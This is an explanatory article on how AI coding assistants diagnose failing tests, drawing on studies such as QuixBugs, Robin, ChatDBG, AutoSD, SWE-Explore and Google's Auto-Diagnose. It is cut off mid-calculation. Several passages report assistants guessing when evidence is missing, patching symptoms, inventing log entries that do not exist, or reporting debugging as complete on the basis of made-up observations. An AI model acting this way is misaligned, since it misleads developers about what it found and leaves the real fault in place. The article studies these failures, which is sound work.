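# Bug explanations from AI coding assistants: why they go wrong and how their quality is measured

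## What an explanation of a failing test has to contain

AI coding assistants are language models that developers use to write, review and debug source code. Debugging often starts from a failing test. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. It fails when the two differ, or when the program crashes or never finishes. The developer pastes the test, the error message and some of the code into the assistant and asks why the test fails. The assistant replies with a few paragraphs of prose and often a changed version of the code. Some assistants work as agents, which can search files, run commands and edit code over many steps, so they may gather the evidence and make the change on their own.

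An AI assistant's explanation of a failing test may be right, wrong, or so general that it would fit many other bugs. All three kinds can be fluent and mention the correct error message, so a developer who does not yet understand the bug has trouble telling them apart. Researchers have tried several ways to grade these explanations, and each depends on some view of what a good explanation contains. A five-line function is enough to work out what it should contain.

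### The gcd function from QuixBugs

QuixBugs is a collection of 40 short programs, each in Python and Java and each with a mistake on a single line. Lin, Koppel and colleagues (2017), in *QuixBugs*, took the programs from a contest that gave programmers one minute to find the fix and paid $100 for success. The *QuixBugs* repository also holds tests and corrected Python versions. One program computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, print the faulty version:

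```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder of a division. For 35 and 21 the right answer is 7. The call gcd(35, 21) starts with b at 21, so it skips the first branch, computes 35 % 21 = 14 and calls gcd(14, 21). Now 21 goes into 14 zero times, which leaves a remainder of 14, and the next call is gcd(14, 21) again. Nothing changes from there on. Python allows about a thousand nested calls by default and then stops with a RecursionError. (This input comes from a case that Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reports in a study of models as code reviewers.)

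The repair is to write the last line as `return gcd(b, a % b)`. The calls then run as follows:

```
gcd(35, 21) -> gcd(21, 14) -> gcd(14, 7) -> gcd(7, 0) -> 7
```

*An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) gives the two facts behind this: gcd(a, b) equals gcd(b, a % b), and gcd(a, 0) is the absolute value of a. The first holds because a % b equals a minus some multiple of b. Any number that divides both a and b therefore divides a % b, and any number that divides both b and a % b divides a. The two pairs have the same common divisors, so they have the same greatest one. Each remainder is smaller than the divisor, so the second argument keeps falling (21, 14, 7) until it reaches 0.

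The faulty call, gcd(a % b, b), has the correct mathematical value, because the order of two numbers doesn't affect their greatest common divisor. A reader who checks only that each call preserves the answer will therefore find nothing wrong. But the calls make no progress, because the function checks for 0 in the second argument, which stays at 21.

### From fault to failure

A fault, also called a bug or defect, is the mistake in the code. In gcd, it is the order of the arguments in the last line. A failure is the wrong behaviour that someone observes, such as a failing test. The fault leads to the failure through a wrong program state, in which some variable has a value that it should not have. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls this middle stage an "error". *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*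 (Laprie) describes how activation turns a fault into an error and propagation turns the error into a failure. Developers also use "error" for the message on the screen, so "wrong state" is less ambiguous. In the gcd run, the wrong state appears at the second call, which receives (14, 21) instead of (21, 14), and the failure comes hundreds of calls later.

A fault does not always make a test fail. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) lists three conditions for a failure: the program has to reach the fault, its state has to become wrong there, and the wrong state has to spread to the output. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) reports that Li and Offutt added a fourth condition, that the test's own check has to reveal the problem.

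The call gcd(7, 0) fails the first condition because it returns 7 from the first branch and never runs the faulty line. For the second, Abou Assi and colleagues use a function that should return the middle one of three numbers x, y and z, but in one branch picks y instead of x. On the input (2, 1, 3) it returns 1 instead of 2. On (3, 3, 5) the same faulty line runs, but x and y are both 3, so picking y makes no difference. A wrong state can also disappear before it reaches the output. If a variable holds 4 instead of 1, and the program then uses only its remainder after division by 3, the result is 1 either way. Finally, a test that calls the middle-number function on (2, 1, 3) and checks only that the result is one of the three inputs would pass despite the wrong output.

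Tests often pass even though the program's state went wrong. Abou Assi and colleagues wrote checks by hand to detect wrong states for 395 real defects in Defects4J, a benchmark of bugs from Java projects. Tests that passed in spite of a wrong state outnumbered failing tests by about 38 to 1. One project, Closure, supplies more than half of the tests, so the ratio may be different in a small library. Still, a developer with one failing test will often have many passing ones that ran the same faulty line. Identifying the line does not explain why this test fails and the others pass, so an explanation also has to give the conditions under which the fault makes a test fail.

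The symptom is what a developer sees at the point of failure, such as an exception or a wrong value. In gcd, it is the RecursionError. The root cause is the fault together with the conditions that led to the failure, and removing it makes the failure disappear. In gcd, it is a recursive call that leaves b unchanged, combined with a nonzero b. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) defines a failure explanation similarly. The explanation should link the observed failure to the code and conditions that produced it and identify what must change, beyond describing the symptom. The paper turns this definition into a rubric of six criteria, most of them scored by a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

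### Location, explanation and patch

An assistant's reply can contain a location, an explanation and a patch, which people easily confuse. Fault localization means naming the file, function or line that contains the fault. The explanation is the assistant's text on why the failure happened, and the diagnosis is the explanation's central claim. A patch is a proposed change to the code. A rationale is an explanation that supports a patch or a verdict, such as a reviewing model's reasons for rejecting a program. If the rejected program was correct, the verdict is a false rejection.

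Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, asked people for all three separately. Eleven professional software engineers and one researcher worked on 27 real bugs in the Unix tools find and grep. One bug made a search for files less than two days old return files exactly two days old. The option for "less than two days" is written `-2`, and the function that reads the minus sign also moved a pointer past it. On the second call to that function, the pointer was already at the digit, so the program read the option as "exactly two".

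The participants largely agreed on where the bugs were and how they came about. But while 97% of their patches passed the failing test, only 63% passed the researchers' code review. One of the incorrect patches for the find bug put the pointer back only after a minus sign, so searches with a plus sign stayed broken. A person can write that patch even after finding the right line and diagnosing the bug correctly. The patch is called plausible because it passes the available tests, a label that applies whether or not a patch is correct. Automatic repair tools also produce plausible patches that are incorrect. In *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) collected 64 plausible patches from five tools and found that 33 were incorrect.

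A good patch can also come with an explanation that partly misleads the developer about the bug. Sobania and colleagues showed the faulty gcd to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which replied that the function appeared to be correct. When they gave it the RecursionError for the inputs 4 and 5, ChatGPT traced the loop correctly, but it also blamed the base case, the branch in which a recursive function stops calling itself, for testing b instead of the remainder. The base case was correct, and the repaired function above keeps it. ChatGPT's patch changed both branches, so that the function stops when a is 0 and otherwise calls gcd(b % a, a). This works because it is the same algorithm with the roles of the two arguments swapped.

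Models sometimes rewrite the function from scratch without diagnosing the bug. Sobania and colleagues did not count such rewrites as fixes, even when they worked, because the model had not found the bug.

An explanation can just as easily get only the location right. Suppose an assistant points to the last line of gcd and claims that `%` should be `//`, which gives the quotient without the remainder. That is the faulty line, but the reason and the fix are both wrong. With the change, gcd(35, 21) calls gcd(1, 21), which calls gcd(0, 21), which repeats the same call forever.

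### Three answers to the same failure

Suppose a developer sends an assistant the faulty function, the failing test for 35 and 21, and the RecursionError. Here are three invented replies.

> Answer A. The function exceeds Python's maximum recursion depth because it calls itself too many times. You could check that the base case is correct. If your input needs deep recursion, you can raise the recursion limit.

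> Answer B. The base case tests the wrong variable. The remainder ends up in a, so the function should stop when a is 0, not when b is 0. Change the first branch to `if a == 0: return b`.

> Answer C. `b` never gets smaller because each call passes it on unchanged as the second argument. From `gcd(14, 21)` onwards the arguments repeat, so `b == 0` is never true. Swapping the arguments gives `return gcd(b, a % b)`, which returns 7 for the test input.

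Answer A is a generic explanation. It would fit many different faults, so it does not identify the one in this program. Ye and colleagues list five programs in the Java version of QuixBugs that fail with a stack overflow, the Java counterpart of Python's RecursionError. Answer A would fit all five, though each has a different kind of fault. In gcd two variables are swapped; the others have a missing line, an index off by one, a call to the wrong method and a wrong comparison operator.

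General advice about base cases and recursion limits would fit the same error in much larger programs too. *ExecCritic* (2026), a paper on coding agents that test their own repairs, describes an agent working on the web framework Django. The agent's first patch failed with "maximum recursion depth exceeded in comparison", the exact message that Sobania and colleagues got from gcd. The patch rebuilt part of a database query with the same XOR ("exclusive or") connector that Django was trying to translate, so each translation produced another XOR to translate. The fix was to use AND there, which the general advice would not have revealed.

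Answer B is specific, and it sounds reasonable, because the remainder really does end up in a. A trace disposes of it. With B's change, gcd(35, 21) finds a at 35 and calls gcd(14, 21), which finds a at 14 and calls gcd(14, 21) again. The loop is the same as before. On other inputs, though, B's change does make a difference:

| Version of the function | gcd(35, 21) | gcd(42, 21) | gcd(7, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
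| Original, at any recursion limit | RecursionError | RecursionError | 7 |
| With the change from answer B | RecursionError | 21 | ZeroDivisionError |
| With the change from answer C | 7 | 21 | 7 |

B's version returns the right answer when the second number divides the first, as with 42 and 21, because the first remainder is 0. If the second number is 0, a case the original handled correctly, B's version tries to divide by zero.

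Answer C covers the whole chain, from the unchanged argument through the repeated calls to the recursion limit. It is grounded, meaning that a developer can check its statements against the code, test or logs supplied. It is also actionable, meaning that the developer can use it to decide what to inspect, run or change next. Answer B has both properties too, since it makes a specific claim about the code and proposes a specific edit, but its claim is false, so an explanation can be grounded and actionable and still be wrong.

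A and B waste a developer's time in different ways. After reading A, the developer inspects the base case, finds nothing wrong, perhaps raises the limit and gets the same crash a little later. The developer still hasn't started looking for the fault, and because almost nothing in A is false, no experiment will show that A should be dropped. B takes up only one edit and one test run if the developer reruns the test that failed, so it probably wastes less time than A. B does more harm if the developer tries the change only on 42 and 21, sees the right answer and moves on. The original fault then remains, gcd(7, 0) no longer works, and the developer believes the bug was in the base case.

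## Why chat assistants describe the symptom instead of the cause

The whole gcd function fits into a chat message, and it contains both the crash and the fault. In larger programs the crash and the fault are often in different functions, and a developer who doesn't yet understand the bug can't know which other function to paste. The assistant then has accurate information about the symptom but none about the cause.

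Assistants built into a code editor collect some evidence themselves. In early 2024, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, had access to the exception, the call stack and the local variables at the point of the crash. The call stack is the list of functions that have started but not yet finished. When a function returns, it drops off the list and its local variables disappear. If it returned a wrong value, a function still on the stack may hold that value, but the stack doesn't show how the finished function produced it.

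### An empty string and the reason for it

Chopra, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Interaction Patterns for Debugging*, gave developers a bug of this kind, which they adapted from an issue in the open-source library protobuf-net. A test in the language C# converts an address to text in the JSON format and then converts the text back. In outline:

```
// in the test
string serialized = address.ToJson();
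Address address2 = Address.FromJson(serialized);  // exception here

// in ToJson
serializer.WriteObject(stream, this);
// missing: stream.Position = 0;
// ... then read the text from the stream and return it
```

`ToJson` writes the address into a stream, which has a current position, like the cursor in a text file. Writing moves the position to the end. `ToJson` then starts reading from there instead of going back to the start, so it finds nothing and returns an empty string. `FromJson` can't convert an empty string, so it throws a `SerializationException`.

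`ToJson` has already returned by the time the exception occurs. *Let's Fix this Together*, a longer paper on the same work by Bajpai, Chopra and colleagues (September 2024), points out that `ToJson` is absent from the exception's call stack. The assistant could see that `FromJson` had received an empty string, but it had no information showing why.

Copilot Chat still answered in one turn. It attributed the failure to either a faulty conversion of the address or an empty string, and suggested that `FromJson` check for an empty string and throw an exception with a clearer message. When the user objected to throwing an exception at all, it suggested catching the exception inside the test and reporting a failure there. The test still fails with either change, but with a different message.

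Chopra and colleagues attribute such answers to tuning, which teaches language models to give a complete answer in one turn, so they fill gaps in the evidence with guesses. Sending more evidence at the start would only partly help, because a debugging session offers more code and values than fit into a model's input, and someone has to know which of them matter.

The explanation "the string is empty" is true, and a developer can confirm it in seconds, but it is generic because it would fit any fault that leaves the string empty. The root cause is that `ToJson` does not reset the position, and adding checks to `FromJson` will not fix that.

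### The Robin study

Chopra and colleagues at Microsoft built an assistant called Robin that can ask for missing information before it answers. Robin's model first judges whether the bug is easy enough for an immediate reply. If it isn't, Robin asks the developer for code or variable values and explains how to get them with the debugger. It also suggests replies the developer can click.

On the address bug, Robin noted the empty string and asked for the value of `serialized` before the call to `FromJson`. That was empty too, so the problem had to occur earlier. Robin then asked for the code of `ToJson`, recognized the missing reset, and supplied the line to fix it.

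Twelve Microsoft developers with one to 21 years of experience each did one task with Robin and the other with Copilot Chat, with six developers using each assistant on each task. They had 15 minutes for the address bug and 25 minutes for the second task, which came from YamlDotNet, a library that reads YAML files. In the second task, the developers saw a YAML exception wrapped around an arithmetic overflow, but the fault was several calls away in a function that mishandled the lowest possible integer. Robin told one participant to set a breakpoint, a line at which the debugger pauses the program, and check whether a variable held 9223372036854775808, which is one more than the largest signed 64-bit integer.

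The developers located the fault in 11 of 12 sessions with Robin and 5 of 12 with Copilot Chat. They also resolved five times as many bugs with Robin. The published test statistic is consistent with 11 fixes using Robin and 2 using Copilot Chat. None of the six Copilot Chat users found a fix for the YAML bug. They used the full 25 minutes, spending an average of 7.2 minutes with the assistant and 17.8 minutes on their own.

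Bajpai and colleagues later reported results for 16 developers, with GPT-4 behind both assistants:

| Task and assistant | Located, 12 developers | Located, 16 developers | Fixed, 16 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address bug, Robin | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Address bug, Copilot Chat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| YAML bug, Robin | 5 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| YAML bug, Copilot Chat | 2 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

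Robin's advantage over Copilot Chat in bugs fixed fell from five times to 3.5 times in the larger study. Several of that study's quotations match those in the first word for word, so it seems to have added four people to the original twelve. If so, the four new participants fixed three bugs with Robin and two with Copilot Chat. Four people are too few to settle much, but their results suggest that the factor of five was partly luck.

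There are other reasons not to take the factor literally. The researchers were testing their employer's product on colleagues, some of whom they recruited through other participants. The significance test treats the 24 sessions as independent, although each person contributed two. Robin could ask questions, but it also had debugging instructions and better suggested replies than Copilot Chat, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. The baseline is also long out of date, partly because Microsoft has since built Robin into Copilot Chat.

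The result is more convincing as evidence that questions help when the cause isn't in the information the assistant starts with. In both study tasks, the cause was hard to see from the crash. In the warm-up task, where a list index was out of range, the two assistants helped about equally, and Robin answered at once without asking anything.

Most participants rejected Copilot Chat's patches. One complained that the patches were attempts to "cure the symptoms instead of the actual disease". But in the larger study, Bajpai and colleagues saw premature patches distract less experienced developers from their own plans, and five of these developers sometimes accepted one. A generic explanation may waste only a few minutes of an experienced developer's time, but a beginner may mistake it for the answer.

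### Letting the model use the debugger

Robin relied on the developer to fetch the missing values. One expert in the study asked why, if Robin could already identify the next step, it didn't take that step itself. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets the model do this by passing its commands to an ordinary debugger and returning the output before it answers. The model can move through the call stack, print variables, evaluate expressions and look up a function's source code.

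In one example, a student program draws five random samples from a list of red and blue marbles and should compute the proportion of blue marbles in each. A check fails because the list of results doesn't have five entries, and the user asks why. The model prints the list's length, 150, and then looks up the functions involved. One of them, `proportion_blue`, returns the sample instead of a proportion, so the list contains every marble from all five samples. Like `ToJson`, `proportion_blue` had returned before the program stopped.

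Levin and colleagues tested ChatDBG on 22 bugs in student Python programs. The programs were unpublished, so the model, a version of GPT-4, couldn't have seen them in training. An answer counted as a success if it explained the error accurately and gave a usable fix. The researchers ran each program ten times in each of five configurations:

- The default stack is a standard stack trace with a few lines of code and the question "why?". This is roughly what a developer would paste into a chat.
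- The enriched stack adds more code, together with the types and values of the variables in each function on the stack.
- The third configuration also lets the model run debugger commands.
- The fourth replaces "why?" with a question about the intended behaviour, such as why the program can't sample 100 rows.
- The fifth adds one follow-up message.

The enriched stack helped somewhat with crashes. It did little for many of the failed checks, where the relevant computation had finished before the program stopped. The success rate was 57% with debugger commands, 67% with the specific question, and 85% with the follow-up.

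According to Levin and colleagues, ChatDBG diagnosed errors almost twice as well as the enriched stack alone. They describe Robin as roughly equivalent to the enriched stack because Robin couldn't inspect the program any further on its own. But Robin's users supplied the missing values, while the enriched stack configuration consisted of one question and one answer, which makes it more like the old Copilot Chat than like Robin. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Robin, but it does support the idea that one-turn answers fail for lack of run-time evidence.

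The results also depended on what the model could look up. Some of the programs were notebooks, in which a user runs pieces of code separately and in any order. For these, ChatDBG has a command that collects the earlier code a variable depends on. Without that command, giving the model control of the debugger rarely improved the results.

Missing evidence was only part of the problem, because some first answers had stopped too early. The follow-up message added no new facts and only asked the model to continue its reasoning and give a fix, yet success still rose by 18 percentage points.

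Levin and colleagues tested ChatDBG on eight bugs in C and C++ programs. In half of them, the program writes more text into a fixed-size space than it can hold. The model explained the crash correctly in nearly every run, but it often patched only the symptom. For the overruns, it tended to suggest copying only as much text as fits, which silently cuts off the input. Overall, 36% of its suggestions fixed the root cause and another 55% fixed only the immediate one. Which fixes count as root-cause fixes depends partly on how the program is meant to behave. The researchers decided in advance that a program should, for example, warn about an overlong argument instead of shortening it, and a model can't learn that preference from a debugger.

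### Testing the guess before writing the patch

A model with a debugger can still settle on its first idea. AutoSD, which Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable automated debugging via large language model-driven scientific debugging*, developed, makes it test the idea first. The method follows a procedure that Andreas Zeller had recommended to human programmers in 2009. The model gets the faulty function, the failing test, the error message and, if there is one, the bug report. It then goes through these steps:

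1. It writes a hypothesis about the bug and predicts what an experiment will show if the hypothesis is true.
2. It writes the experiment, which either pauses the program at a line and prints a value or changes the code and reruns the test.
3. A separate program carries out the experiment and returns the actual result as the observation.
4. The model concludes that the observation supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.

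After at most three rounds, AutoSD removes the rejected hypotheses and prompts the model for a patch. For gcd, one round could test answer B, the claim that the base case checks the wrong variable. The model would predict that the test passes, the changed code would produce another RecursionError, and the model would reject the hypothesis. In the next round it could print `b` at each call, and the output would be 21 every time.

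AutoSD works better when its experiments are real. Kang and colleagues tested this on 200 small Python programs into which they had inserted bugs. When the model made up the observations, the share of runs with a plausible patch dropped from 73% to 63%. The model's confidence also became misleading. AutoSD lets the model declare that debugging is complete, and with real observations, runs with this declaration were 12.4 percentage points more likely to produce a plausible patch. With made-up observations, they were 11 points less likely to do so.

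AutoSD repaired bugs about as well as the same model without the loop. It correctly fixed 187 of the 200 small programs, compared with 177 when the model wrote a patch straight away. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, AutoSD fixed 76 bugs in the older version and 113 in the newer one, while the model without the loop fixed 87 and 110. AutoSD took more than nine minutes to produce ten patches, compared with two minutes without the loop. For the extra time, developers get an explanation with observations they can check.

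Kang and colleagues tested whether that explanation helps people review patches. The 20 participants were eight undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional developers. Each judged whether six patches were correct, with AutoSD's explanation for three of them. The study used 12 bugs, six of them real. Reviewers with the explanation were more accurate on five of the six real bugs, and they took about the same time as those without it.

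One of the real patches added a call that converts text to lower case, which looks arbitrary by itself. The explanation included an experiment in which the header value "Chunked", with a capital letter, appeared in the running program. Of the reviewers who saw the explanation, 75% found it helpful. For one of the inserted bugs, though, accuracy fell because some reviewers accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny.

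The study compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show that the debugger output made the difference. However, 80% of participants said the execution results increased their trust. Only one of the six professionals was satisfied with AutoSD. The professionals found the explanations wordy and felt they lacked a connection to what the software was supposed to do.

AutoSD often failed because it tried to pause the program at a line that never ran. Kang and colleagues examined 25 cases in which the model had rejected all its hypotheses, and they found this problem in 13 of them. In one of the 13, the model then attributed the failure to the test. These failures occurred even though AutoSD had received the faulty function at the start. In the address bug, that would be like having `ToJson`, which Robin had to ask for, in the first message.

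### Debugging products since 2024

Robin, ChatDBG and AutoSD ran on models from the GPT-4 period or earlier, so their success rates are out of date. Their methods have since moved into commercial products. Microsoft's *Transform your debugging experience with GitHub Copilot* (2024) introduced a button in Visual Studio that has Copilot debug a failing test. Copilot sets breakpoints, starts the debugger, reads the variables when the program pauses and advises the developer whether to keep looking or fix the code.

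A year later, the agent in Microsoft's *Debugging, but Without the Drama (A Visual Studio 2026 Story)* (2025) looks at the failing test, its code and recent changes, guesses, applies a fix, runs the test and tries again if necessary. The workflow in Microsoft's *Stop Hunting Bugs* (2026) is closer to AutoSD. The agent proposes a root cause from a bug report and sets breakpoints. The developer triggers the bug, and the agent uses the live values to confirm the hypothesis or rule out possible causes. If the developer approves the fix, the agent applies it and runs the program again.

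These are a company's descriptions of its own product and don't measure how often the diagnosis is right. The order of the steps also matters, because an agent that edits until the test passes may end up with a plausible patch but no correct diagnosis. Checking its hypothesis at a breakpoint before editing gives it some evidence for the cause.

### The right file but few of the lines

General coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can search a project's whole repository, meaning all of its files. The user doesn't have to paste `ToJson` into a chat, but the agent does have to find it. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents find relevant code. The benchmark has 848 reported issues from 203 open-source repositories, which average about 760 files and 180,000 lines of code each. For each issue, the agent has to return the five most relevant regions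 of code, each a range of lines in a file.

Zhang and colleagues identified the relevant code by collecting at least two successful repairs of each issue by strong models and keeping the lines read in all of them. A model proposed additions, and the researchers checked the result by hand. These "core" lines average 1,578 per issue, in about four files. On a sample of 150 issues, the researchers also had a separate agent attempt the repair with everything except the selected regions hidden.

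| Method | Core files found | Core lines found | Issues repaired from the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 15% | 48% |
| Codex | 65% | 19% | 50% |
| AweAgent | 68% | 14% | 41% |
| CoSIL | 54% | 79% | 59% |
| Text search (BM25) | 8% | 2% | 13% |
| The core lines themselves | 92% | 95% | 60% |

All the agents in the table used GPT-5.4. The general agents Claude Code, Codex, AweAgent, OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent had similar scores, finding about two thirds of the relevant files but less than a fifth of the relevant lines. CoSIL, a specialized search tool, found far more of the lines, partly because it can return whole files.

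Plain text search did badly, and a case from the machine-learning library scikit-learn shows why. A user reported an overflow warning from a function that multiplied two large numbers whose product was too big for a 32-bit integer. Words like "warning" and "overflow" are more common in the project's documentation and templates than in the faulty code, so most of the search results were template files. More generally, *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) includes cases in which the file containing the root cause is not close in meaning to the query.

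The low line scores make the agents' selections look worse than they are. In the scikit-learn case, all five general agents returned the faulty line but scored only 50% to 58%, because the core region continued beyond it. Five function-sized excerpts can hardly cover 1,578 lines, and a successful agent may read many lines that it doesn't need. The table's last column shows that the repair agent still fixed 50% of the issues with Codex's selection, which had 19% of the core lines, compared with 60% when it had nearly all of them.

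But some of the missing lines matter. When Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the core code from the easier issues, few repairs succeeded with a quarter or half of the core regions left, but the success rate rose sharply between half and three quarters. Irrelevant code did much less harm once enough of the core code was there. A repair seems to need several pieces of evidence together, just as fixing the address bug requires both the empty string and the code of `ToJson`. On the harder issues, more context made little difference. The benchmark leaves out issues that no model in the pool could solve, and it grades selected code and repairs, so it gives only indirect evidence about explanations.

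Oddly, the agent repaired the easier issues less often when given a quarter of the core than when given no code. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model partly remembered these well-known projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) offers stronger evidence of this familiarity. Its framework changes how a repository looks without changing what the code does, and this lowered agents' repair rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The agents also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository and locating the relevant code. A company's private code is also unfamiliar, so an agent may have more trouble finding the cause there than its results on public projects suggest.

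## Diagnosing failures from logs

In the address bug, `ToJson` had returned before the exception, but it was part of the same program as the code that crashed. A unit test checks a single function or module, whereas an integration test runs several programs and checks that they work together. These programs, called components, are often servers that exchange messages. Each has its own call stack and writes timestamped entries about its activity to its own log files. Another program, the test driver, starts the components, sends them requests and checks the results.

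When a component fails, the driver often registers only that something didn't happen in time. Here is an invented example, with the logs of three programs merged:

```
14:12:03  driver.info    Waiting for server "orders"
14:12:04  orders.info    Starting with --price_table=prices_v2
14:12:05  orders.error   Table prices_v2 not found, shutting down
14:12:06  cache.error    Could not write to disk, retrying
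14:12:07  cache.info     Retry succeeded
14:13:03  driver.error   Timeout: "orders" not ready after 60 seconds
```

A developer who opens the driver's log sees only the first and last lines. Any fault that keeps `orders` from starting could cause the timeout, and the actual cause is in a different file. The error in `cache` is harmless because the retry worked, but it has the same severity level as the error that caused the failure.

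Real logs are much longer. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 16 log files and 2,801 lines per failing integration test, with means of 26 files and 11,058 lines. In a Google survey of 6,059 developers, diagnosing these failures was among the five most frequent complaints. In a follow-up survey of 116 developers, many said one diagnosis takes more than an hour, and some said it can take more than a day.

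### How Auto-Diagnose works

Ziftci and colleagues built Auto-Diagnose, a tool that runs whenever an integration test fails during code review, the stage at which a colleague checks a change before it enters the shared code. It covers tests that run in isolation from outside services, so an outage elsewhere can't be the cause. The tool works in four steps:

1. It collects the logs of the driver and all components, leaves out messages below the "info" level, and sorts the rest by time into one stream, as in the example above.
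2. It puts the stream into a fixed prompt, together with any notes about the components.
3. It sends the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model from 2025, with settings that keep the answers nearly the same from run to run. Google had not trained the model on these logs.
4. It posts the answer as a comment, called a finding, in Google's code review system, and turns the log lines in the answer into links.

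The prompt divides the analysis into stages. The model first scans the log sections and reads the notes. It then looks at the test failure, summarizes the errors, works out which component failed, and searches the remaining sections for a likely cause. The prompt also includes an instruction to compare error messages with the arguments used to start the component. In the example, `prices_v2` appears in both, which suggests that the argument contributed to the failure.

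After drafting a conclusion, the model has to judge whether it has enough information for one. Most of the prohibitions on speculation apply at this stage:

- If the logs show which component failed to start, the model may use only that component's log lines for its conclusion.
- If the logs contain no lines from that component, the model must not draw any conclusion.
- The model must not guess about a component or make assumptions about the infrastructure.
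- If it still doesn't understand the cause, it should name the logs it would need.

Every test log shows that the test exited after an interrupt signal. This could be mistaken for the cause of a failure, so the prompt includes a note that it is normal.

The answer contains a conclusion, the steps of the investigation and the most relevant log lines, each with its file, timestamp and the source code location that produced it. An average run uses about 110,600 input tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 6,000 output tokens. Half of the findings appeared within 56 seconds and 90% within 346 seconds, so a developer often has the answer before starting to read logs.

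The rule about a component's own log lines prevents some guesses, but it could also block correct answers. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop whose front page returned cart errors. In the `cart` service's log, refused connections to the `inventory` service rose from 43 before the incident to 609 during it, while messages about successful stock lookups fell from 3,205 to zero. Working from a single prompt, GPT-6 Luna used the `cart` log to correctly identify `inventory` as the cause. If `inventory` had failed to start and left no log, a strict reading of Auto-Diagnose's rules would have forbidden that conclusion.

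### What counted as a success

Ziftci and colleagues first tested Auto-Diagnose on 71 randomly selected failures from 39 teams. Three developers from Google's integration test infrastructure team, each with at least five years of experience, assessed the answers and settled disagreements in a meeting. They counted 64 successes (90.14%). With only 71 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 81% to 95%.

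An answer counted as a success if its conclusion or any of its listed log lines "provide accurate context for the root cause of the failure", so one good log line could be enough. In the example, an answer that blamed the disk error in `cache` would pass if it also listed the line about the missing table. The share of correct conclusions is therefore at most 90%, and Ziftci and colleagues don't report it separately. The three experts also hadn't written the code or tests they were judging, so they may have misjudged some causes.

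Models sometimes find the right evidence and then choose another explanation. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examines 100 cases in which a simple agent failed to identify the root cause in a system of many small services. In 57 cases the agent stopped before it reached the cause. In 35 it included the cause in its answer but ranked another candidate higher, and in the other eight it found explicit evidence of the cause and then discarded it. Under a criterion as lenient as Google's, many of the 35 would probably count as successes.

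Bi and colleagues use a stricter criterion, counting an answer as correct only if the first component it lists is the right one. They tested 90 incidents from eight public datasets. Their simplest method, which is similar to Auto-Diagnose, puts the relevant measurements and logs in one prompt. It was right about 65% of the time on average across three mid-priced models from 2026, while a general coding agent that could explore the data reached about 77%. The incidents differ from Google's test failures, so the criterion may account for only part of the gap to 90%. The criterion also applies only to the location of the fault, not the explanation.

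### When the logs are missing

The three experts also investigated the seven misses and found that all had incomplete logs. In four, the test driver had crashed and its logs had not been saved properly, and in the other three the same had happened to a component. Auto-Diagnose therefore met the lenient criterion whenever the logs were complete. The misses also led to the discovery of two bugs in Google's test infrastructure.

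Ziftci and colleagues don't report what Auto-Diagnose wrote in those seven cases. Under the prompt's rules, it should have declined to give a cause, at least where the failed component had left no log. It did decline in some later cases. One developer they interviewed, who had received a finding that more information was needed, asked, "Doesn't it have all the logs?" This was again due to one of the infrastructure bugs. Robin could have asked the developer a question at this point, but Auto-Diagnose can only post its finding.

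By the time of the paper, Auto-Diagnose had posted around 20 such findings in 224,782 runs. That is surprisingly few, because about 22,000 runs would have been affected if logs were missing as often in daily use as in the 71 test cases. Google may have fixed most of the logging problems before the launch, the remaining logs may often have contained enough evidence, or Auto-Diagnose may often have given a cause without the evidence for it. The published data don't show which explanation is correct.

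A language model may invent an answer even when told to report that there is nothing more to find. In *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management*, Bui, Grintz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o trace failures in the automated build and release process for SAP's HANA database, where one job can start another. The model had to follow the chain of failed jobs to the last one and then reply that there were no more. In ten of 76 failures, it reached the last job but invented another from the log. When given background on the process and its log format, the model located 74 failures correctly, up from 64.

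Records of past failures helped even more with the proposed solutions. The number of exact solutions, meaning those without unnecessary steps, rose from 13 to 70 of 76. But Bui and colleagues built the records from the same 76 failures and don't mention excluding a failure's own record from the search. The result shows that the model can apply a known solution when a failure recurs, but it is little evidence of how well the model handles new failures. Applying known solutions is still useful, because the 76 failures had only 18 different causes.

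### What the feedback buttons measure

Google switched Auto-Diagnose on for all its code changes in May 2025. The tool went on to post findings for 52,635 different tests, and developers could respond to each finding with a button:

| Button | Who can click it | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Please fix (PF) | Reviewers of the change | 436 |
| Helpful (H) | Its author | 51 |
| Not helpful (N) | Its author | 30 |

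Ziftci and colleagues calculate two rates from these clicks:

```
not-helpful rate = N / (PF + H + N) = 30 / 517 = 5.8%
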